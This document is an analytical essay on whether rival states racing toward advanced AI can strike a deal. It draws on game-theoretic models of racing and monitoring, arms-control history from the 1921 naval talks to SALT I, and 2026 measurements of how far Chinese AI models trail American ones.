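When both sides know they are level, the race is therefore most dangerous without a deal, and conditions are most favourable for an equal deal. The bargaining formula used earlier missed part of this because it kept the danger at 20 percent however close the race was. Here a smaller gap gives the leader more reason to settle, both because it could hope to win less and because the race is more dangerous.

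Beyond the cutoff, a leader refuses an equal deal even though the race may still be very dangerous. At a gap of 0.5, for example, it prefers to race despite a 44 percent chance of disaster. In general, it refuses whenever the chance of disaster is below half of η. If η were 0.1, it would refuse only when that chance was below 5 percent.

An unequal deal can work when an equal one fails. At a gap of 0.72, the leader expects 0.80 from racing and would accept a safe arrangement that gave it at least a 78 percent chance of coming first. The laggard would then get about 0.30, compared with 0.08 in a race, so it should also accept. Once the gap reaches 0.9, the race is already safe and a deal adds nothing.

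Parity also makes cheating attractive when the race is decisive. Suppose two evenly matched states have promised to take full precautions. If the better performer always wins, a state that secretly drops a tiny part of its precautions is almost certain to win safely, which gives it an expected payoff of nearly 1 instead of 0.55. If *m* is 6, a cheat can expect at most about 0.64, because luck still gives its honest rival a fair chance. Racing openly would give each state about 0.20. So when luck matters more, a deal between equals needs less protection from cheating, but the danger it prevents is also smaller.

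### Seeing what a rival is doing

In these models, states know each other's capabilities but cannot watch and respond to each other's behaviour. Watching can produce restraint even without a treaty.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that advance at the same speed until each stops for good. They suggest that the model may also apply to the United States and China. Only pushing the frontier further creates danger, so the danger ends once both firms have stopped. If a firm's rival has already stopped and another month of progress would raise the firm's profits by 2 percent, the firm would continue if that month carried a 1 percent risk of disaster, but not if the risk were 3 percent.

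If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where the risk outweighs the gain from continuing alone. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and will have too little to gain from continuing. This result requires both firms to be rational and each to know that the other is.

When each firm is slow to learn that the other has stopped, both may race until a disaster happens, because the first to stop would fall behind for too long before its rival reacted. Faster detection rules this out, but each firm would still prefer to stop second, so it may wait until it sees the other stop.

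Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm suspects its rival might be a fanatic that will never stop. If the suspicion is strong, the firms always race to disaster. If it is moderate, they may either stop at once or race forever, and better monitoring can worsen the outcome before improving it. A firm that can detect a stop fairly quickly loses little by waiting for its rival to stop first, but if both wait, neither stops. Stopping first becomes safe again only when detection is faster still.

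A modest improvement in monitoring could do less than hoped to help two governments cooperate. Washington might decline to pause because it expected to learn within a few months whether Beijing had paused, and Beijing might reason the same way.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the same economists, also shows when restraint can survive secrecy before a product's release. Firms promise to advance no faster than safety research, but secrecy delays the discovery of violations. If running ahead of safety research carries little risk, the promise fails however quickly violations are discovered. If the risk is high enough, the promise can hold however long discovery takes. At intermediate levels of risk, it holds only if the delay is short.

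A promise of restraint can survive much longer delays in learning a rival's progress when the risk of disaster is higher. Suppose, for illustration, that full-speed progress raises a firm's profits at a rate of 60 percent a year and lowers its rival's at 40 percent. Safety research advances at half that speed, and firms discount future profits at 30 percent a year. If running ahead of safety carries a 12 percent yearly risk of disaster, the promise survives only if firms can hide their progress for no more than about six months. If the risk is 20 percent, it survives a delay of almost three years. Prompt information makes restraint workable but doesn't guarantee it, because in both cases each firm will still race if it expects the other to.

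The paper suggests outside evaluators who work inside a company and report on its unreleased models. Between rival states, the same inspectors would pose a problem because their findings could lead a country to speed up as well as stop. If they confirmed that China had stopped training larger models, the United States would have a reason to stop too. But if they reported that China was only two months behind, the United States might have a reason to hurry, or might learn which methods to copy.

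Political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom *The Manhattan Trap* cites, consider this conflict between openness and security a main reason arms control fails. A state may prefer an arms race to inspections that expose its military secrets. *The Manhattan Trap* suggests the conflict may be less severe for superintelligence, because states could keep the computers that train their largest models separate from those that run military AI. It also argues that the benefits of a treaty would be so large that states would tolerate some leaks. That is plausible if they already fear the race, but a government that doubts the danger will have less reason to accept the exposure.

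### What accurate knowledge changes for a deal

Learning the truth removes mutual optimism, but whether that prevents a disaster depends on what the states can do next. Suppose two states are exactly level in a race without luck, with η at 0.9. Each wrongly thinks it leads by 0.72 and assumes the other knows it. Each expects 0.80 from racing, so both reject an equal deal worth 0.55. Because both think they are comfortably ahead, they also take 80 percent of the possible precautions, and the chance of disaster is only 20 percent.

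Inspectors then show the two states that they are level. While they were mistaken about this, each was actually getting 0.44 on average. If they can make a binding deal, both now want one, and each gets 0.55, a little more than before. If they cannot, both drop their precautions and disaster is certain.

Governments could reduce this danger by agreeing on the consequences before they exchange the information. They might sign a deal that takes effect only if inspectors find that the gap is below a set limit. Two overconfident states could accept it, because each would expect the inspectors to find that it had a large lead and would think it was giving up very little. They would still have to let the inspectors in and agree on how to measure the gap.

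Accurate knowledge can also make a deal harder by removing mutual pessimism. Suppose one state leads by 0.72 but believes the race is level, while its rival knows it is behind. The leader will accept an equal deal. If it learns of its lead before agreeing, it will hold out for the 78 percent chance described above. The rival can still offer that, so agreement remains possible, but a matched pause or equal partnership may no longer be enough. Stafford and Trager's technology-sharing pact is more fragile, because a leader will stop sharing if it learns that its rival is too far behind to threaten it.

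Accurate knowledge also does not solve the commitment problem that arises when a follower could catch up during a pause and reopen the deal. Better information could even make the leader more likely to refuse, because a leader that underestimates how fast its rival is improving may sign a deal it would reject if it knew the true rate.

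## What arms talks from 1921 to 1972 show

Rival governments had at least four chances to limit their most important weapons between 1921 and 1972, and they took two of them. Historians have since learned much of what each government believed about its rival, so these cases offer a rough test of the arguments so far.

### The Washington Naval Conference, 1921–22

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building large warships. When their delegates met in Washington in November 1921, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes surprised them by proposing to scrap many battleships, including some still under construction, and to stop building new ones. The Americans wanted to fix the strength of the American, British and Japanese fleets at a ratio of 5:5:3, but Japan wanted 5:5:3.5. Naval officers on both sides thought the difference might decide whether Japan could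 hold off the American fleet in a war.

The American delegation knew that Japan would accept a ratio of 3 to America's 5, because an American codebreaking bureau under Herbert Yardley was reading Japanese telegrams. According to the U.S. Army, the bureau deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages in a few months. *Issues in British and American Signals Intelligence, 1919-1932* (Ferris, 2016) recounts that some of them gave the lowest ratio Tokyo would accept, which helped the Americans hold out for it. The NSA records the final ratio as 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan, with 1.75 each for France and Italy.

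The Americans learned from the telegrams how little Japan would accept, but not much about how strong it was. Battleships were easy to count, and everyone already knew that Japan had the weakest of the three fleets. Even when both sides' strength is known, a state that makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer without knowing its rival's minimum may offer too little and end up at war. If it could read the rival's instructions, it would offer exactly enough to avoid war and keep all the gains from peace for itself.

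Knowledge gained from codebreaking cannot create a deal when no terms are acceptable to both sides. At Geneva in 1927, British codebreakers were reading the main American and Japanese codes, but talks on smaller warships still collapsed. Britain would accept equality with the United States only at a number of ships that Congress refused to pay for. In London in 1930, British codebreakers were again reading the other delegations' messages, and the three powers reached an agreement. By then both Britain and the United States had new governments, and the British prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, had given up several earlier British demands. Even in 1921 the codebreaking may not have mattered much. Ferris points out that Britain and the United States both demanded the 5:5:3 ratio from a strong position, and that the *New York Times* had guessed Japan's limit.

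Japan had good reasons to accept an unequal deal. According to Ferris, it would have fallen much further behind if all three countries had kept building. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the Japanese delegation, saw that a treaty would also shrink the American fleet. The delegates had an economic motive too, and The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* quotes their wish to "escape the burden of defense that stifles our industry".

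The United States probably agreed because it did not want to pay for a race it could have won, even though it gave up more ships than anyone else. After the conference, Britain and Japan built up to their limits and added many cruisers, which the treaty did not restrict. The United States could have done the same but would not spend the money, and Ferris estimates that its real position slipped until the ratio between Britain, the United States and Japan was almost 5:4:3. What a government can gain from a race depends on what its legislature will fund as well as on what its shipyards can build.

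### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and both superpowers knew it. That June, Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with an American plan for international control of atomic energy. It grew out of an earlier American proposal, the Acheson-Lilienthal report. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes that report as focusing on control of uranium, because nobody can build a bomb without it, however much they know. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would reduce its arsenal in stages, each beginning only after the matching international controls were in place. The Soviet Union replied five days later with its own proposal, which was to ban the bomb first. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, it argued that talks could not be fair while the United States could use its monopoly to coerce others.

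Each plan would have required one side to move first and trust the other. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have accepted controls on its own programme while the United States still had bombs and could stop disarming halfway. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have given up its lead in exchange for a promise it could not yet check. In a telegram that June, the American ambassador in Moscow called inspection the basic issue and accused the Soviet side of trying to obscure it (*The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*, 1946).

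The Soviet position later softened, at least on paper. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* draws on cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. In November, after a Soviet scientific adviser had warned that Moscow seemed to oppose any checks, Stalin let Molotov propose permanent international inspection. But Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and the Wilson Center doubts that he thought an agreement possible or even desirable. In December, ten of the UN commission's twelve members voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then kept the plan from taking effect.

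The Americans overestimated how long their monopoly would last. In October 1946, American intelligence analysts expected the Soviet Union to be able to produce a bomb between 1950 and 1953. It tested one in August 1949, and American aircraft detected radioactive debris from the test a few days later. If Washington had known in 1946 that its monopoly would last only three more years, it would have had less to lose by offering better terms.

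Better terms might not have secured an agreement. Andrei Gromyko, who negotiated for the Soviet Union, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew President Truman would not give up his. Gromyko had an interest in portraying the failure as inevitable, but Stalin's crash programme to build a bomb supports his claim.

Japan and the Soviet Union both knew they were behind, but Japan signed a treaty and the Soviet Union refused to. Japan expected to fall further behind without one, while Stalin was working to catch up. The terms also differed. Japan kept a fleet three-fifths the size of the American one, while the Soviet Union would have had to give up the bomb altogether. Two cases are too few to show which difference mattered more.

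### The missile gap, 1957–61

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, and within weeks it launched the first two satellites. American intelligence agencies had little idea how many missiles would follow. CIA (1975) traces the "missile gap" controversy to an estimate later in 1957, which suggested that the Soviet programme might be on a "crash basis". Khrushchev's boasts encouraged such fears. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* also blames Soviet secrecy and, on the American side, poor intelligence collection and biased analysis.

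The agencies disagreed widely. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), a CIA memo from May of that year, lists the predictions they made in 1960. The Air Force, which would operate America's own ICBMs, gave the highest figures. By September 1961, the agencies had much better evidence, including photographs from the new Corona satellites. They cut the numbers sharply in a joint estimate, later published by the State Department as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), though the Air Force dissented. The table compares these figures with an October 1963 estimate, also published by the State Department.

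| Estimate of Soviet ICBMs ready to launch | In 1961 | In 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10 to 25 | 75 to 125 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |
| Estimate of October 1963 | – | 105 to 120 |

The Air Force's first prediction for 1963 was about six times too high, while the joint estimate of September 1961 was about right. According to that estimate, the first Soviet ICBM was probably too cumbersome to deploy in large numbers, so Soviet leaders had built few and concentrated on its successor. The Soviet Union did have 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them aimed at Europe. Khrushchev therefore had some basis for claiming great striking power, but not against American territory.

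Soviet leaders knew how few ICBMs they had, and many American officials thought their own country was behind or soon would be, so there was mutual pessimism about ICBMs. If the simple claim were right, the two countries should have found it easy to agree on a limit. They did not agree on one, and according to Bird and Bird the United States started or accelerated about a dozen weapons programmes at once.

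The Americans did not know that the Soviet leaders were pessimistic too. They thought they faced a confident rival, which gave them reason to build more weapons and little reason to expect a fair offer. Khrushchev could not correct them without giving up his bluff, which helped him in the dispute over Berlin. An inspected limit on ICBMs might have suited him very well, but inspectors would have found that he had almost none.

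By late 1961 the bluff had failed. In October the American deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, said publicly that the United States was the stronger nuclear power, which showed Soviet leaders that Washington knew they were behind. The Soviet Union kept building ICBMs, and no treaty immediately followed. In 1962 it secretly sent some of its many shorter-range missiles to Cuba, within reach of the United States. Historians disagree about Khrushchev's motives, but a common explanation is that he wanted to make up for his shortage of ICBMs. If that is right, he behaved like the follower in the model by Stafford and colleagues, who gambles because waiting looks worse.

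### Why states refuse to show their strength

Inspectors could have settled the missile dispute years before the satellites did. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states seldom allow such inspections because they face a trade-off between transparency and security. An arms limit needs enough openness for each side to be confident of detecting cheating, but inspectors who look for banned weapons may also learn where other weapons are, how well they work and how to attack them.

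In their model, one state promises not to arm and the other monitors it. Monitoring has to be good enough to deter secret arming, but it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather break the deal and use what it has learned. The two states could always find a deal if inspections revealed only cheating, however strong the temptation to cheat, but if inspections reveal too much, there may be no level of openness that works.

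Suppose, for illustration, that two states agree to split a prize worth 1 equally, and one inspects the other. The inspected state would get 0.8 by cheating undetected and 0.3 if caught, so it will comply if inspectors catch at least 60 percent of cheating. Without inspections, the inspecting state expects 0.3 from breaking the deal. If perfect inspections would raise this only to 0.4, the deal is safe. If they would raise it to 0.8, and weaker inspections would raise it in proportion, then inspections that catch 60 percent of cheating would raise it to 0.6. The inspecting state would prefer that to the 0.5 it gets by complying. Giving it a larger share would not help, because the inspected state would then have more reason to cheat.

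The 1922 naval treaty avoided this problem. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that spies and other sources would soon report one, so the treaty needed no inspectors. Between the wars, the great powers also discussed limits on armies and air forces, but these were much harder to check from outside, since a factory that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers. France insisted on inspections. Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have discovered how low its military stocks had fallen, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". France would then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

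Britain in the 1930s and the Soviet Union in the late 1950s were weaker than others believed, so both stood to lose by revealing their true strength. This is a serious problem for the idea that rivals should exchange information about their strength before they negotiate. The state whose strength is most overrated has the most reason to refuse, and its rival can misread the refusal. In the 1990s, Iraq kept inspectors out of Saddam Hussein's palaces and his bodyguards' offices because it feared that the United States would use what they learned to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended.

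One solution is to reveal less. For the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American negotiators devised a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving a Soviet factory was of a banned type without revealing the details of the others. A device like this can detect cheating, but it would do little to correct a mistaken belief about who is ahead. Two overconfident rivals in AI could likewise each prove that they were respecting a limit on training without revealing how good their best models were. But the ability to prove this would not help if overconfidence kept them from agreeing on a limit.

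Coe and Vaynman give less weight to beliefs about who is ahead. They argue that even officials who want nuclear superiority should prefer to get it cheaply, so such beliefs alone should not prevent a deal. This holds if the rival accepts that it is behind, because a treaty can then preserve the gap, but not if both sides insist on superiority. Their model cannot settle the question because they assume that each state knows everything relevant about the other except whether it is secretly arming, which rules out mutual optimism about strength.

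### SALT I and the ABM Treaty, 1972

Satellites let each superpower count the other's missile launchers without its permission. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on nuclear forces, with inspections, but the talks failed. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) of 1969 to 1972 succeeded without inspectors because, according to Coe and Vaynman, satellites had by then become good enough to replace them. Satellites could photograph silos but couldn't count missiles stored in warehouses, so the negotiators chose to limit launchers.

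In the meantime, the Soviet Union had caught up with the United States and in some respects overtaken it. The 1972 agreement froze land-based launchers at 1,054 for the United States and about 1,600 for the Soviet Union, and allowed the Soviet Union more submarine launchers than the United States. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, signed the same day, limited each country to two sites for missiles that could shoot down incoming ones. Under both agreements, each country checked the other's compliance by its own means of observation, and neither was allowed to interfere with the other's.

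Unlike exchanged information, satellites let each government judge the other's strength without taking its word or letting foreigners into its own bases. Because the agreements openly depended on satellites, each side also knew that the other could count its launchers. On launchers, at least, the two sides came close to judging each other's strength accurately.

Satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried. The United States was ahead in fitting several warheads to one missile and had more long-range bombers. The 1972 agreement limited neither. An American official could therefore accept a lower ceiling on launchers and still believe the United States was ahead, while a Soviet official could point to the higher Soviet ceiling. Disagreement about which measure mattered, which earlier looked like an obstacle to dividing a prize, may have helped in 1972 because each side kept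 the advantage it valued.

Some Americans saw the talks as a way to gain an advantage. According to Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), the Nixon administration sought advantage as well as disarmament and stability when it pursued the ABM Treaty. This resembles the moratorium model by Roussel and colleagues, in which overconfident rivals can accept a limit because the contest continues and each expects to win it. Congress still objected to unequal numbers and asked that any later treaty not set lower limits for the United States than for the Soviet Union.

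Other things besides satellites changed after 1964. A freeze that year would have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States, which was reason enough to refuse it. By 1972 a freeze no longer had that effect. Both governments had also learned from the Cuban crisis how close they could come to nuclear war, and spending on missile defence had become so unpopular in the United States that the Senate came within one vote of blocking it in 1969. In *What History Can Teach*, Cameron (2020) thinks the search for a stable nuclear balance cannot account for the talks, and that the superpowers also used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance.

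### How well the cases fit the claim

Only SALT clearly fits the simple claim, since the two sides were roughly level, both had good evidence of it, and they reached an agreement. The missile gap fits worst, because both sides thought they were behind in ICBMs and they raced to build more. A defender of the claim could reply that the Americans knew they had far more bombers, so they were not pessimistic about their nuclear forces as a whole. That weakens the counterexample, but pessimism about the weapon in dispute still did nothing to produce a deal.

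The claim doesn't apply to the Washington Conference or the Baruch Plan, because in both cases the rivals agreed about who was ahead. None of the four cases properly tests the claim that rivals struggle to agree when both think they are ahead. The closest is 1946, when the Americans overestimated how long their nuclear monopoly would last and Stalin was already working to end it. But Stalin knew he was behind, and his refusal can be explained without overconfidence.

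Differences in how easily each side could monitor the other fit this record at least as well. Both agreements covered things that each side could count without the other's permission, battleships in 1922 and launchers in 1972. The Baruch Plan and a limit on ICBMs in the late 1950s would have needed inspectors. This pattern supports Coe and Vaynman, but it does not show that beliefs about strength are unimportant. Satellites showed each government how strong its rival was and would also have revealed cheating, and there is no way to separate these two effects in the history of SALT.

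## What Washington and Beijing believe, and what measurements show

By 1972, satellites let the United States and the Soviet Union count each other's missile launchers. AI models are easier to examine in one respect, because anyone can test a model once its developer releases it. Recent estimates mostly put Chinese models two to eight months behind American ones. None puts China ahead overall, but the estimates are a poor guide to which country will be ahead in two years.

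### How far behind Chinese models are

Many of these estimates compare "open-weight" models, which anyone can download, with "closed" ones, which customers can use only through a service the developer controls. This is close to comparing China with the United States. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed.

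The newest estimate comes from Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a summary of a Japanese news report, describes his method. He scores every model on one fixed version of an index of tests. When a company releases an open model, he counts how long ago a closed model first scored as well. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched an Anthropic model that was 64 days old. Most other open models came out two to six months behind. By 3 December 2026, K3.1 Pro was still the best open model, and 93 days had passed since an American model first reached its score.

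In September, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, estimated the gap at 4.4 months. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla used data from the research group METR. METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how many hours they would take a human. Mozilla calculated that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about a year. But Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy.

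Epoch AI's figures do not show the gap closing. Chinese models lagged American ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026, compared with three months in Epoch's earlier study of 2023 to 2025. Epoch combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026. The first American model to score higher was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was released on 18 November 2025 and scored 153.5. By this simple comparison, K2.6 was five months behind.

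The American government's estimate is less favorable to China. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) put it about eight months behind. CAISI ran nine sets of tests in five fields, from mathematics to hacking, and gave each field equal weight. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. Each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were more than 12 times V4 Pro's.

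Chinese models are particularly weak at hacking. In July 2026, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute published a joint test of Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. Part of the test measured whether a model could turn a known software flaw into a working attack, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent. Another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, did better. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, calls it the best open model at hacking and says it is about as capable as closed models were six to seven months earlier.

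| Comparison | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models, general tests | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Open and closed models, length of task | to 1 September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking | second half of 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Open and closed models, general tests | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, CAISI's tests | April 2026 | 8 months |
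| DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, DeepSeek's tests | April 2026 | 2 months |
| Chinese and American models, general tests | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average |

Commentators disagree about where the gap is heading. *China narrowing AI gap with US*, published in the state newspaper China Daily in October 2026, put it at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. Ahmed (2026) warned in late November, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that the lag could reach nine months because of export controls and an American crackdown on copying. Raschka's figures, from a week later, don't show this yet.

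### Why the estimates disagree

The measured gap between American and Chinese models depends most on the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own figures showed V4 Pro level with two-month-old American models, while CAISI found it level with one that was eight months old. V4 Pro was close to GPT-5.5 on some public tests, scoring 90 percent against 96 on one set of science questions. It did much worse on tests that developers could not easily prepare for, scoring 46 percent against GPT-5.5's 79 on a mostly secret set of abstract puzzles and 44 against 78 on an unpublished programming test.

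One explanation is that developers tune their models to do well on public tests. Epoch suspects that developers of open models do this more, and warns that its estimate may therefore understate the gap. But the secret tests also cover different skills, so a model could do badly on them even if nobody had tuned it for the public ones. CAISI chose its tests before it saw any results, so it could not pick only those that made DeepSeek look weak. Still, CAISI is not neutral. NIST describes it as part of an effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI", so Beijing has some reason to discount what it publishes.

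Estimates also depend on what counts as catching up. Because scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random resamples of the test results. It counted an open model as having caught up with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5 percent of these recalculations. If Epoch had required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher, the average lag would have been six months instead of four.

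The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. A follower's lag is smallest on the day it releases a model, then grows by a day each day until it releases a better one. K3.1 Pro, for example, went from 64 days behind to 93 within a month. Two officials can therefore quote different lags and both be right, if one uses the figure from release day and the other uses a later one.

A gap given as a percentage is harder to interpret than one given in months. On 3 December the best closed model scored 368 on Raschka's index and the best open one 337, a difference of about 8 percent. This is compatible with China Daily's 3 percent because each index has its own scale. A small difference in score can also represent a lot of work. Some scales change over time. Kimi K3 scored 57 on a well-known index in the summer, but after the publisher replaced some of the tests in September, a stronger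 American model scored only 53.

A model can also be near the front in one skill and far behind in another. K3 briefly led a public ranking for designing web pages. *日、美合作AI實力調查 中國Kimi K3排名第6*, a Taiwanese news report from 聯合新聞網, describes a Japanese-American comparison in which K3 came sixth overall, ahead of models from Google and SpaceXAI, but 33rd for avoiding unethical answers. In the government hacking test, K3 scored less than half as much as the best American models.

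Tests may miss changes in how useful the models are. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that almost nobody did valuable work with DeepSeek's r1, despite the alarm it caused in 2025, but that K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the programming tasks that companies pay Anthropic for. If they are right, Chinese models have become more serious competitors even though their lag in months has hardly changed.

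A government that considered all of this would probably conclude that Chinese models are three to eight months behind in general, and closer to eight months behind in hacking. An official could honestly cite either figure.

### Chips and adoption

The gap in chips is much wider. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports that the top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese rent abroad. The think tank IFP estimates that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. By that reckoning, American developers could lose half their computing power and still keep about three quarters of that lead.

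American AI companies have far more money to spend on chips. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

Each country leads on some measures of AI adoption. Microsoft estimates that a larger share of Americans than Chinese use AI, but CSIS calculates that this amounts to about 150 million users in China and 58 million in the United States. A McKinsey survey from March 2025 found almost equal adoption among organisations in Greater China (56 percent) and North America (57 percent). In 2024 China had more than five times as many factory robots as the United States, while three American companies supplied over half of the world's cloud computing. Chinese models are also popular abroad. In August 2026 seven of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers,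 were Chinese, though closed models had taken 96 percent of the revenue there in mid-2025.

### What American leaders say

"We are leading China, and all others," President Trump wrote in September 2026, according to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News. He has often said that the country that leads in AI "wins", and he has warned that regulation could let China take the lead. A day after his post, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States needed more open models to counter China's.

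David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, sounds more worried. He has said that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead", so every month counts. When K3 came out in July 2026, he complained about blocked data centres, state regulations and proposals to make companies seek approval before releasing new models. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote, according to News Anyway's *Kimi K3 AI Model Rattles Markets and Splits Expert Opinion* (2026).

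Such warnings are about what would happen if the United States slowed down while China carried on. A person can accept them and still be very confident that America would win if nothing held its companies back, and a government considering a treaty compares it with that unrestricted race. An official who believes that America would lose if it regulated AI alone, but has a 70 percent chance of winning if it doesn't, will ask for good terms in a treaty.

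Others in Washington do seem to doubt that the US lead will last. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian describes asking people there how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could safely slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, and current policies imply that a bigger lead is always better. Many of the people Qian asked accepted that Chinese models are behind but worried that China would soon catch up through some other advantage, such as its electricity supply or its engineers.

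Qian thinks most of these fears are exaggerated. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of what China consumes, and power is of little use to an AI developer without chips. Of 100 leading AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Qian's account of opinion in Washington rests on conversations during one trip, so it is better evidence that the fears exist than of how many officials share them. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) calls China's progress one of the biggest unknowns in AI security.

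### What Chinese leaders say

There is much less evidence of what Beijing's leaders believe. The China Daily article is a useful clue because a state newspaper was willing to print that Chinese models are still behind. The article also emphasised that the gap had never been smaller. An official who believed both things would accept that China is second today and expect it to do better later.

In a September 2026 article about the dangers of AI, Chen Yixin, who runs China's Ministry of State Security, singled out the most powerful models from Anthropic and OpenAI and warned that someone could use them to attack China's critical infrastructure. This suggests he takes the hacking ability of American models seriously, and the tests give him reason to. But the head of a spy agency has a professional interest in foreign threats, and he could fear American models without thinking China will lose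 the race.

Other Chinese statements from the same month concern American motives. The foreign ministry condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" after Anthropic's chief executive called for both slower development and continued limits on chip sales to China. A social media account linked to Chinese state media said that serious talks could begin only after the United States had applied safety rules to its own companies. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, was friendlier, saying that the two countries increasingly needed to cooperate on AI. None of these statements shows whether Xi Jinping thinks China will win, and his advisers have not published any estimate they may have given him.

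Chinese companies are more specific. Moonshot said K3 was behind the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall but better than each company's second-best. DeepSeek's published test results imply that V4 Pro was about two months behind. Both companies want to impress customers, so their admission that they are behind is more believable than their account of how close they are. Neither speaks for the Chinese government, which may view their chances differently.

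### What the public thinks

Many people outside China think it has already overtaken the United States. The British firm Public First asked people in 15 countries which of the two was ahead in AI capability and innovation. Wilkins reports in *Consensus Grows That China Is Crushing the United States at AI* that more respondents chose China than the United States in 11 of them. The exceptions were Japan, India, Vietnam and the United States.

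| Country | United States leads | China leads |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 51% | 24% |
| Mexico | 36% | 49% |
| United Kingdom | 26% | 44% |
| Canada | 27% | 40% |
| France | 27% | 40% |

The headline overstates these results. In none of the countries in the table did a majority choose China, and about a third of Canadians chose neither country. Wilkins also counts as doubters the 49 percent of Americans who did not choose their own country, but about half of them said they did not know. He does not report how many people Public First interviewed or exactly how it worded the question. People answering such a question may be thinking of cheap Chinese apps or factory robots, where the case that China leads is stronger than it is for the best models.

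Public opinion matters here mainly because it affects which agreements a government can sign. An American president whose voters think their country is winning may find it hard to defend a treaty that treats China as an equal. The quarter of Americans who think China leads might welcome such a treaty, or they might want the United States to compete harder.

### Which case the two governments are in

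The two governments seem to agree that today's best American models are ahead of China's. Trump says so, and China's state press accepts it but disputes the size of the gap. The simple claim is about rivals who both think they are ahead, both think they are behind or both think they are level, so it does not apply here. The bargaining arithmetic instead implies that the two could reach a deal on terms that favoured the United States.

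Their beliefs about how the race will end may be less compatible. American leaders mostly talk as if their country will win unless it holds itself back, while Chinese state media describe a shrinking gap. Suppose American officials give their country a 70 percent chance of winning and Chinese officials give theirs 45 percent. If both put the risk of disaster at 20 percent, a deal is possible only if the United States gets between 56 and 64 percent of the prize. If both put the risk at 10 percent, no deal is possible, even though both agree that the United States leads today.

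Washington and Beijing therefore probably agree about who leads now, and each is probably mildly optimistic about its own chances of winning. The evidence that they agree is that their public statements match the test results. The claim about optimism is closer to a guess, because no leader on either side has given odds. It could be wrong about Washington in particular. If the fears Qian describes are common among senior officials, some of them may privately think the United States has no better than an even chance.

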